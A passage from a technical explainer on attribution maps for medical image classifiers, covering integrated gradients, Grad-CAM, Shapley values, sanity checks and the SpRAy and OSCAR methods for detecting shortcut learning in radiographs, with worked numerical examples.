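The averaging is meant to reduce speckle in the map. In the example, it also gives the marker some attribution, because the gradient is 4 in any copy where the noise pushes m below 0.5. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, this happens in about 16% of copies, and the marker's attribution is about 0.63. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it almost never happens, and the marker's attribution is again close to zero.

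Integrated gradients deals with saturation more directly. It starts from a baseline image x′, moves in a straight line to the real image, and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Suppose both inputs are 0 in the baseline. At a fraction α of the way along the line, the opacity is 0.6α and the marker's brightness is α. The marker's gradient is 4 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so it averages 2. Multiplying by the distance of 1 gives the marker an attribution of 2.0. The opacity's gradient is 1 throughout and its distance is 0.6, so its attribution is 0.6. The two attributions total 2.6, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Attributions always add up to this difference, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps; *Rethinking Visual Attribution for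 Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) used 36.

### What a baseline can hide

Completeness holds for every baseline, including ones that hide the shortcut. In the next table, the opacity stays at 0 in the baseline and only the marker's brightness varies.

| Marker in the baseline | Attribution to marker | Attribution to opacity | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
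| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 (white) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With a mid-grey or white baseline, the marker gets no attribution for the same model and image, because the baseline is already bright enough in that corner to trigger the model's full response.

With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the image gets an attribution of exactly zero, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Many radiographs have black borders, where the X-ray beam did not reach or where software padded the image to a square. Suppose one hospital's images have such borders and a model has learned to add points for them, with f = o + 3(1 − b), where b is the brightness of the border. An image with o = 0.6 and b = 0 scores 3.6. Measured from a black baseline, the border gets 0 and the opacity gets 0.6. Measured from a white baseline, the border gets (0 − 1) × (−3) = 3.0, which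 reveals the shortcut, but the opacity gets (0.6 − 1) × 1 = −0.4. The patient's hazy lung is now compared with a completely opaque one, so it counts as evidence against disease.

An inverted marker, with dark letters on a pale background, causes the same problem. With a black baseline, the letters receive no attribution, though the pale pixels around them still can. Some of the emergency department files in the pneumonia study had inverted colours, so this can happen with real data.

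No single shade is neutral, so it is sensible to compute the map from at least a black and a white baseline. Another option is to average over real radiographs. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used 50 random images from the training hospital as the reference set. This avoids strange comparison images, but a cue that is common in the reference set gets little attribution. If 80% of the reference images had a marker as bright as the patient's and the rest had none, the patient's marker would get only 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4.

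Developers sometimes tune the baseline. In the work on chest X-ray language models, the baseline was either a zero image or the mean pixel value, whichever did better on a training set. If "better" means that the attributions fall closer to where doctors see disease, tuning could select a baseline that hides a shortcut.

### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion replaces one region at a time and records the drop in the score:

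Aᵢ = S(x) − S(x with region i replaced)

Occlusion needs only the model's outputs, so a hospital could use it on a commercial product. A 320-pixel image cut into 40-pixel squares has 64 regions and needs 64 extra runs of the model. The fill colour acts as a baseline too, since painting the marker black in the first example gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2.0, while painting it mid-grey gives 0. A radiograph with a black square in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may change because of the square instead of what it covers. Masking experiments meant to confirm that a model relies on a feature need to control for this.

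Occlusion also fails when cues are redundant. Suppose a radiograph has two markers, both at full brightness, and the score is 2·max(m₁, m₂). Hiding either marker leaves the score at 2, so both get an attribution of 0 even though together they account for the whole score. This could happen with real radiographs, because the pneumonia study found that many separate regions can each reveal the hospital.

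Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by considering every combination of regions. Let v(T) be the output when only the regions in set T are visible and the rest come from a baseline. With n regions, region i gets

φᵢ = Σ over T of [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

where T runs over all sets of the other regions and |T| is the number of regions in the set. This is the average amount that region i adds if the regions appear one by one in random order. With two redundant markers, whichever appears first adds 2 and the other adds 0, so each gets 1. In the first example, where the two inputs simply add up, a black baseline gives 2.0 and 0.6, as integrated gradients did.

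An exact calculation for 49 regions would need about 560 trillion combinations, so practical tools estimate the values. The best known is SHAP. Chapagai and colleagues ran a version that uses gradients and 100 random samples per map. LIME, a related method, hides random sets of regions and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting outputs. For LIME, they used 1,000 altered copies of each radiograph. They ran both methods on only part of their data because of the computation required.

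### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is the method that medical papers on convolutional networks use most often for comparison with radiologists. The last convolutional layer of such a network divides the image into a coarse grid. Each cell of the grid has many activations, one per channel, and each channel responds to a different pattern. Grad-CAM first computes a weight for each channel k by averaging the gradient of the class score over all Z cells:

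αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(u), summed over the cells u

It then adds up the weighted channels in each cell and sets negative totals to zero:

L(u) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(u))

Consider a grid of four cells and two channels. The first channel responds to hazy lung and has an activation of 2 in both cells on the right. The second responds to a marker and has an activation of 4 in the top left cell. All other activations are 0, so each channel averages 1 over the grid. If the prediction layer gives these averages weights of 1.0 and 1.5 and adds a constant of −0.5, the logit is 2.0. With four cells, the gradients are 1.0/4 = 0.25 for the first channel and 1.5/4 = 0.375 for the second. Multiplying by the activations gives 1.5 in the top left cell, 0.5 in each cell on the right, and 0 in the bottom left. (The averaging in the formula changes nothing here, because the gradient is the same in every cell.)

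The four values add up to 2.5, which is the logit minus the constant. Chapagai and colleagues point out that, for networks that end in an average and a weighted sum, the full map before clipping always distributes the class score over the image. It therefore can't serve as an independent check on the score.

However, the link between the map and the score is exact only at the last layer. Each cell's activations depend on a large area of the original image, often much larger than the square the cell covers when software enlarges the grid to the size of the radiograph. In DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, a 320-by-320-pixel image yields a 10-by-10 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels.

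Setting negative values to zero can also remove a shortcut from the map. If the marker came from a clinic with mostly healthy patients, its weight might be −1.5 and the top left cell would have a value of −1.5 before clipping. The map for "disease" would show nothing there, although the marker lowers the score a lot. Seeing this effect requires a second map for the negative of the logit.

### Maps for transformers

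Many newer medical models are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens. In the standard design, an extra class token gathers information from the patches, and the prediction layer uses only that token.

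Plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion work on a transformer without modification. Grad-CAM needs a grid, so researchers arrange the patch tokens in their original positions and treat them as cells. Chapagai and colleagues did this with the 400 patch tokens of ViT-B/16, at the input to the last attention step. The map would have been blank if they had used the tokens after that step, because those patch tokens no longer affect the class token and their gradients are zero. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. They found that the papers often didn't state the choice of layer, gradient and way of combining tokens, so two papers that report "Grad-CAM on a transformer" may have used different methods.

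Attention rollout uses the attention weights themselves. If A_L is the table of weights in layer L, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for the part of each token that passes through unchanged, then

R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_{L−1}, with R₀ = I

The map is the class token's row of the final R. In a one-layer model, if the class token gives a marker patch an attention weight of 0.4 and a lung patch 0.1, their rollout values are 0.2 and 0.05. The formula does not include the class score, so a model that scores 14 diseases from one class token has the same rollout map for all of them, and the map does not show whether a patch raised or lowered a score.

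| Method | What it needs | Point of comparison | Detail of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Gradients | A tiny change to the image or to noisy copies | Pixel |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients at many steps | A baseline image | Pixel |
| Occlusion, LIME | Outputs only | The image with regions replaced | Region |
| Shapley values | Outputs, or gradients in some fast versions | One or more reference images | Region or pixel |
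| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients of one layer | Activations of zero in that layer | Grid cell, such as 32 × 32 pixels |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights of all layers | None | Patch, such as 16 × 16 pixels |

### Does the map change when the model does?

The workflow's first premise is that the map shows what the output depends on. If so, the map should at least change when someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and made new maps at each stage. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

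Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, did too. Both methods make crisp, attractive pictures, but an edge detector produced similar ones without using a model.

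In the integrated gradients map, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when they took the signs into account. The outline survives because the method multiplies by the brightness of the pixels. For a linear model and a black baseline, pixel i gets wᵢxᵢ, so random weights yield a noisy copy of the image. A white marker on a black background may therefore stand out in such a map whether or not the model has learned to use it as a shortcut.

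*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) shows a limit of checks that compare saliency maps from trained and untrained networks. The original checks mostly used images with a single object in the middle. An untrained network responds to that object too, so similar maps may be correct for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld made images from pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these images because it highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. This setup is closer to a radiograph that contains both a lung and a marker.

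Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the randomisation test is scored. The usual similarity measure, SSIM (the structural similarity index), compares the patterns in two images and gives 1 for identical ones. A method that returned pure noise would get a nearly perfect result, because two noise maps share no pattern. They also show that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, changing the layers above cannot make that pixel affect the output, so a faithful map should stay blank there. When they hid the highest-scoring regions and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient and integrated gradients, though it had done worse than both in the randomisation test.

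Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, repeated the weight randomisation on networks for chest radiographs. A method passed if randomising the whole network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's image did.

| Method | Photographs and small test images (Adebayo and colleagues) | Collapsed lung (Arun and colleagues) | Pneumonia (Arun and colleagues) |
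|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Depends on whether signs count | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Only Grad-CAM has consistent results, and the two teams got opposite results for guided backpropagation. Their different pass marks may explain part of this, but the table supports Yona and Greenfeld's point that the result depends on the task. Running the check on the model and images in question therefore makes more sense than relying on a published list of approved methods. A failure is a good reason to try another method. A pass shows only that the map depends on the model, which it may still misrepresent.

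### Maps against radiologists' outlines

Most evaluations in medicine compare the map with a region that a radiologist marked as diseased. Arun and colleagues did this for eight methods, treating each pixel's attribution as a prediction that the pixel was diseased. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the pixels with the highest attributions are mostly diseased and cover most of the disease.

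| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the eight methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all training and validation outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best of the eight methods (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average outline is the same for every patient, yet only XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients and scores whole regions, did significantly better. XRAI also agreed best with the radiologists, but it failed the randomisation test on both diseases, meaning its maps depended too little on the trained weights.

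Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a larger comparison, published in 2022 and led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta. The team tested seven methods on ten findings in chest radiographs and had a separate group of radiologists mark the same images as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally performed best, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24.0% lower than the radiologists'. Its hit rate, the share of images where the map's highest point falls inside the outline, was 29.4% lower. The maps did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For lung lesions the overlap was 76.2% lower, although for consolidation the maps did better than the radiologists.

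One of the ten findings, "support devices", is relevant to shortcuts because it includes chest drains. The network recognised these devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the highest point of the map fell on a device in only 35.5% of images. The radiologists' hit rate was above 90%. The network may have used indirect signs of a device in some images, but it seems more likely that the map's grid is too coarse to show thin tubes well. If so, a practitioner could miss a drain shortcut because the map's peak fell next to the drain.

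For the other findings, a poor match with the outlines is hard to interpret. The map may be wrong about the model, or it may correctly show that the model is using something other than the disease. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a chest tube can indicate a collapsed lung while lying mostly outside the outlined region. Outlines are therefore a poor test of whether a map can reveal a shortcut, though they are a fair test of whether it can show a doctor where the disease is.

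### Current models

Grad-CAM maps from newer networks still locate findings less reliably than radiologists do. On 520 findings from the same collection of outlined radiographs, Chapagai and colleagues measured a Grad-CAM hit rate of 0.575 for a DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for the ViT-B/16, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. Both networks passed a randomisation test, so their maps depended on the trained weights. In the images from the training hospital that had reference boxes, the ViT-B/16's map never peaked on a collapsed lung.

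Part of the transformer's poor result may be due to Grad-CAM. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and compared the methods on this score. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well (rank correlation 0.51 to 0.62), but Grad-CAM agreed with neither (0.08 to 0.22). For the DenseNet, Grad-CAM agreed with SHAP, and LIME was the outlier.

Doctors sometimes prefer attention maps to Grad-CAM maps. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of the field, cites a pneumothorax study in which attention maps matched the abnormal regions better and got higher ratings from physicians. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability*, a radiologist assessed 150 Grad-CAM maps of a convolutional network for 3D scans. Only 37 highlighted the right slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The attention maps of the medical slice transformer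 did better. But these ratings measure agreement with a doctor, and a model that uses a shortcut ought to produce maps that a doctor dislikes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of a transformer for breast MRI, concludes that clinical plausibility cannot establish the quality of an explanation.

The alternative is to alter the parts of the image that the map marks as important and measure how much the output changes. The breast MRI study did this and found that the ranking of the methods depended strongly on the details of the test. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not carry over reliably to transformers. One common measure of faithfulness hardly distinguished between the methods. Attention rollout gave stable maps that located objects poorly,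 and it could not be computed for six of the seven transformer variants. Practitioners currently cannot choose any method based on its general record.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether attribution maps can be used to detect wrong diagnoses. For every finding that a network reported, they divided the share of the attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A map with 90% of its attribution in a chest that fills 60% of the image would score 1.5. The DenseNet's typical score was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect findings. At the training hospital, the score distinguished correct from incorrect findings with an AUC of 0.484, no better than chance, compared with 0.646 for the network's own confidence. Adding the score to an error detector calibrated at that hospital raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011 at any of the three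 sites. An attribution map centred on the chest is therefore not evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

The most direct evidence against the first premise comes from a commercial prototype. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest radiographs in ways that experts found hard to detect. The prototype's AUC fell by 8.6% while its saliency map stayed the same, so the map did not show what the outputs depended on in those images. The opposite error also occurs. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found that maps highlighted a marker that the model ignored.

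Developers can avoid some of these problems by building the map into the model. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies each patch of a radiograph separately and combines the results, so the contribution of every patch is known exactly. On the ten findings with outlines, its AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a conventional network. If a corner of the image raised the score, such a model would show it, with no doubt about whether pixels elsewhere were responsible. But the map explains only that model's output, so the clinic has to be using the same model.

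The evidence supports using an attribution map to get ideas about what an existing model might rely on. A map is more convincing if several methods and baselines agree on a region, but even then it can neither establish that the model relies on that region nor rule it out.

### A place without a property

Even a completely faithful map gives only a location. Grad-CAM adds up the channels in each cell, and the sum discards the information about which property matters. In the four-cell example, the top left corner got 1.5 because a channel that responds to markers was active there. If a channel that responds to black borders had been active instead, with the same activation and weight, the map would have been identical.

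A pixel-level map narrows down the location but still doesn't show which feature the model uses there. If it highlights a marker, the model may be using the marker's letter, brightness, typeface or position. If it highlights the upper edge of a lung, the cue may be the thin line of a collapsed lung or the drain that runs past it.

Cues spread over the image, such as contrast, are harder still to identify because they have no single location. If a map highlights the lungs, the model may have used either their contrast or signs of the disease.

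## From attribution maps to a hypothesis that can fail

To get from a highlighted region in one image to a claim about the model, a practitioner needs many images and a hypothesis specific enough for a later test to disprove.

Medical imaging has no standard procedure for this step. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* reviewed 173 papers and analysed 37 of them in detail. It groups their detection methods into those that examine the model, those that examine the data, and those based on uncertainty and bias, and it recommends that researchers develop shared benchmarks. *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual practice as looking at maps one image at a time and judging whether the brightest pixels are relevant to the diagnosis. The result depends on who is looking, but a few rules make the judgement easier to check.

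### Which images, and how many

A sample of the model's mistakes is a natural place to start, but it can hide a shortcut. The drain rule in the invented dataset of 200 patients is wrong for 25 of them. Twenty of those have no drain, so a map has nothing to highlight. A drain is visible in only 5 of the 25 errors but in 80 of the 175 correct answers. It is better to draw images from several groups:

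| Images to include | Reason |
|---|---|
| Confident and correct | A shortcut that predicts the label mostly produces right answers |
| Confident and wrong | The cue and the disease are more likely to disagree here |
| Some from every site and scanner | A cue may exist in only one place |
| Patients with the disease but without the usual treatment | The model has to manage without traces of care |

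The chance of seeing a cue also depends on the number of images examined. If 2% of images contain the cue, the probability that it appears at least once in n randomly chosen images is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Images inspected | Chance of meeting the cue at least once |
|---|---|
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 149 | 95% |

The last row comes from solving 0.98ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3. One sighting is weak evidence of a pattern, and a 95% chance of seeing the cue at least three times takes 313 images. The map also has to highlight the cue when it is present. In the comparison with radiologists' outlines, the highest point of the map fell on a support device in only 35.5% of images. At that rate, the reader would need 421 images for a 95% chance of seeing the map peak on the cue at least once.

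Sampling by site can reduce these numbers a lot. If the 2% all come from one small clinic that puts the same marker on every film, one image from that clinic is enough to find the cue. If the cue is spread evenly across sites, sampling by site doesn't help.

### Reading and recording the maps

Before looking at any map, the reader should write down which structures a clinician would use. For a collapsed lung, these are the thin line at the lung's edge and the dark space beyond it. Doing this afterwards is risky because it is easy to find a medical reason for whatever the map highlights. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, compare reading such pictures to a Rorschach test and warn that people can unintentionally pick favourable examples.

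The reader should compute the map for the class that the suspected cue would favour, whatever the model predicted. To investigate drains, this means computing the map for "collapsed lung" even on images that the model called healthy. The map should also show negative values. Delzer and Bender (2026) show why in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, using a network that recognises smiles. They put a watermark on every photograph and made it bolder on most of the smiling faces. For one unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the map for "not smiling" gave the mouth a positive score and the watermark a negative one. Without the negative values, only the mouth would have stood out, and the map would have looked reassuring.

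For every image, the reader then notes each highlighted region outside the clinical structures, what seems to be there, the site, and whether the model was right. Suppose 60 radiographs from portable scanners have a text marker in the upper left corner and 60 others do not. The maps highlight that corner in 42 of the images with the marker and in 3 of those without it, so the highlighting follows the marker and not just the position. The model was right on 34 of those 42 images, so someone who inspected only its errors would have seen just 8 of them.

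### Rewriting "the model looks at the corner"

At this point the reader might report that the model looks at the corner. Leavitt and Morcos take a similarly vague claim about the role of single neurons and strengthen it in stages until an experiment could refute it. The reader can strengthen the claim about the corner in the same way.

| Claim | What is missing |
|---|---|
| The model looks at the corner | Any result that would contradict it |
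| The maps highlight the corner more often than other regions | A link to the model's output |
| Removing the marker changes the pneumonia score | A direction, a population and a control, since any edit might change the score |

A complete version names the cue, the class, the direction of the effect and the population:

*In frontal radiographs from hospital A's portable scanners, taken of patients without pneumonia, the text marker in the upper left corner raises the pneumonia logit. Replacing the marker with the surrounding background lowers the logit by at least 0.2 more, on average, than replacing a patch of the same size in the upper right corner.*

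The hypothesis fails if, on 200 new images, the whole 95% confidence interval for that difference lies below 0.2. If the interval includes 0.2, the test needs more images. Without a minimum effect size, almost no result could count against the claim, because a very small effect is always possible. The threshold is a clinical choice. Adding 0.2 to the logit moves a score of 0.50 to 0.55, which matters if many patients are near the cut-off.

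Researchers often stop before this stage. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers on game-playing networks and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims using saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the network's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence. One claim was that the network noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this. The survey covers games, not medicine, but researchers in medical imaging use the same kinds of maps and face the same temptation to explain a model's behaviour from them without further tests.

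Atrey and colleagues also tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The claim is that networks that play it well learn to aim at gaps in the wall, and a map did highlight a gap. If the network had learned to recognise gaps in general, mirroring the wall should have moved the highlight to the gap's new position. It did not, so the claim failed at least as a general rule. But this test compares one map with another, so a faulty attribution method could make its result misleading. The marker hypothesis avoids that problem by predicting a change in the model's output.

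### Rival explanations

An attribution map may highlight a marker for several reasons even if the model doesn't rely on it. One is that the attribution method favours sharp edges, and printed letters have many. Leavitt and Morcos point out that edges also attract the human eye, so a map of edges looks convincing whether or not it reflects the model. The weight randomisation test helps to detect this. But the model can also rely on an edge or border, especially if software created it. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* reports that removing the skull from brain scans, a common preparatory step, steered a network towards features that the step had introduced.

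The choice of baseline is another possibility, which a second map with a different baseline can check.

A cue may also overlap the disease. A drain often runs across the collapsed lung, and ink surrounds the mole, so a highlight there could mean that the model is using the cue or the disease. *Mask of Truth* raises the same difficulty for glaucoma. The most useful images show the cue without the disease, such as a radiograph of a re-expanded lung with the drain still in place.

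Finally, the pattern may be due to chance. Suppose each map highlights 5 of 49 regions at random, and the reader inspects ten maps. A given region has only a 1.4% chance of being highlighted in four or more of them. But the reader is watching all 49 regions, so on average 0.67 of them will reach four, and about half of such inspections will turn up at least one "recurring" region. Choosing the region on one set of images and counting it again on ten new ones avoids this problem, because the chosen region would then reach four by chance only 1.4% of the time.

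### Adding up the attribution on a known cue

Even a careful reader can't rule out a shortcut by looking at individual attribution maps. Delzer and Bender note that maps can look valid on images that lack a shortcut cue, even if the model relies on that cue whenever it is present. Pooling the maps from a whole dataset helps with this problem.

If someone can outline the cue, the simplest method is to average the attribution that falls on it. Pfau and colleagues did this for surgical ink in 12,563 photographs of skin lesions, using a second network to outline the ink. In the held-out validation images, ink received more attribution in melanomas, and apparently in seborrheic keratoses (harmless growths), than in most other diagnoses. This suggested the hypothesis that the model used ink as evidence for those two conditions. If so, adding images with more attribution on ink to the test set should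 raise accuracy for those two and lower it for the rest.

That is what happened, with rank correlations of 0.81 for the two conditions and −0.89 for the others. These correlations are less certain than they look because each test set contained all the images from the previous one. In a separate experiment, the model's prediction stayed the same for 52% of images when the researchers blanked out everything except the ink, which gives the hypothesis some support.

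Pfau and colleagues also considered why the ink mattered. A network trained only on ink, with the skin and lesion blanked out, reached an accuracy of 28%, no better than always choosing the most common diagnosis, so the ink's appearance did not predict the diagnosis. Ink also wasn't especially common on melanomas. It was present in 58% of melanoma images and 76% of images of actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch. They suggest that the model confused ink with dark pigment, but they did not test this.

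### Clustering maps to find an unknown cue

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) designed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. It sorts the maps for one class into groups, so a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps and doesn't need to name the cue beforehand. The team made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the model and divides it among the pixels. They then shrank each map to 20 by 20 values and linked it to the most similar maps.

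The links form a table W, in which wᵢⱼ is 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 if they are not. If D is a table with each map's number of links on its diagonal, the graph Laplacian is

L = D − W

The eigenvalues of L, a set of numbers that summarise its structure, show how many groups there are. L has one eigenvalue of exactly 0 for every group with no links to the others. Take four maps, with map 1 linked to map 2 and map 3 linked to map 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. With an additional weak link of 0.1 between maps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is exactly 0 now, but the large jump from 0.10 to 2, called the eigengap, still indicates two groups. A standard clustering algorithm then uses the corresponding eigenvectors to assign each map to a group. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised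 version of L, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.)

They applied this to a public collection of 9,963 everyday photographs and compared a deep network with an older type of classifier. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier. But the older classifier's maps for "horse" fell into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted a source tag in the corner, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones.

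About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed it in years of using the collection as a benchmark. The classifier no longer detected a horse when the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, and it detected one in a picture of a sports car when they added the tag. Clustering the photographs instead of the attribution maps did not reveal the tag.

The deep network ignored the tag but used a different shortcut. Software had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels at the border, which for aeroplanes usually produced strips of plain blue sky. The network used these strips to recognise aeroplanes, and changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the shortcut. Developers often pad radiographs in a similar way, so the example is relevant to medicine.

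A separate group of attribution maps shows only that the model treats some images differently. In chest radiographs, large and small collections of fluid might form separate groups for good medical reasons. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a score for how clearly the groups separate. The score helps a reader decide which classes to inspect first, but a person still has to interpret the groups.

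The source tag was also easy to find because it was common and nearly always near the bottom of the image. A drain can take many paths across the chest, so its maps would resemble each other less. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label cues automatically and found that it struggled with complex features and with datasets in which very few images broke the link between cue and class, the conditions in which a medical shortcut is most likely to form.

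### Comparing three models with OSCAR

Clustering doesn't help much if a person can't see what the images in a group have in common, as with traces of sex or race. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations), which deals with such cues by comparing the attribution maps of three models. The test model is the one under suspicion. The attribute model predicts a trait such as the patient's sex. The baseline makes the same diagnosis as the test model but learned from data in which sex and disease were roughly unrelated. If the test model uses sex as a shortcut, its maps should resemble the attribute model's maps more than the baseline can explain.

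The calculation divides every map into the same regions and ranks them by average attribution, with 1 for the most important. For each model, it takes the median rank of every region over all test images. It then fits a straight line that predicts the test model's ranks from the baseline's, and keeps what is left over in each region r, tᵣ. Doing the same for the attribute model gives sᵣ. The partial correlation is

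ρ = Σ tᵣsᵣ / √(Σ tᵣ² × Σ sᵣ²)

The same number follows from the three ordinary correlations between the models' ranks. If T is the test model, S the attribute model and B the baseline, then

ρ = (ρ_TS − ρ_TB × ρ_SB) / √((1 − ρ_TB²)(1 − ρ_SB²))

Suppose the baseline's ranks correlate at 0.5 with the test model's and 0.4 with the attribute model's. If the test and attribute models' ranks correlate at 0.8, the partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.2)/√(0.75 × 0.84) = 0.76. If they correlate at only 0.2, the partial correlation is 0, because the baseline accounts for all of the resemblance.

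Achara and colleagues tried this on three tasks: identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, fluid around the lungs in chest radiographs, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The attribute was gender for the photographs and sex for the radiographs and brain scans. They gave the test models a severe shortcut. For the radiographs, the training set contained 4,975 images of women with fluid and 4,975 of men without, but only 25 of women without fluid and 25 of men with it.

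The partial correlations were high in all three tasks. To weaken the shortcut, the researchers then used the method's output to reduce the influence of regions that contributed most to the resemblance with the attribute model and increase the influence of regions linked to the baseline. They then measured worst-group accuracy again.

| Task | Network | Partial correlation | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
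|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | ResNet50 | 0.96 | 20.8% | 74.8% |
| Hair colour | InceptionV3 | 0.85 | 17.2% | 38.0% |
| Fluid around the lungs | ResNet50 | 0.91 | 25.9% | 30.3% |
| Fluid around the lungs | InceptionV3 | 0.79 | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| Alzheimer's disease | ResNet50 | 0.89 | Not tried | Not tried |

For faces, this is good evidence that OSCAR found the right regions. Shuffling the regions' weights left ResNet50's worst-group accuracy at 21.1% on average, so the improvement depended on where the weights were placed. For radiographs, the change made little difference. Achara and colleagues suggest this is because the fluid has no fixed position and the traces of sex are spread over the chest. That is plausible, but it means the regions OSCAR picks out in a radiograph are a weak guide to what needs fixing.

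In radiographs, the partial correlation changed with the strength of the shortcut. As the researchers added more women without fluid and men with fluid to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero and worst-group accuracy rose. Testing whether the network's activations encoded sex would not have shown this, because a simple classifier could read the patient's sex from ResNet50 almost as well when the training data were balanced (AUC 0.909) as when the shortcut was strongest (AUC 0.924).

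The p-values tend to make the result look more certain than it is. To test whether a correlation could be due to chance, Achara and colleagues shuffled the regions 10,000 times, which treats them as independent. But neighbouring regions share much of their information, because ResNet50's final grid has only 7 by 7 cells for images of this size, while the finest partition divides the enlarged map into 784 regions. A high correlation also doesn't prove reliance, because two models can use different features in the same place.

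OSCAR requires roughly aligned images, labels for the suspected attribute, and enough data to train a baseline and an attribute model. A developer may have all of these, but a hospital that has bought a finished product usually will not. The method can also miss a shortcut that affects few patients. Because it takes the median over all test images, a cue that the model uses in 2% of them would hardly change the ranks.

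## Testing sensitivity to a named concept

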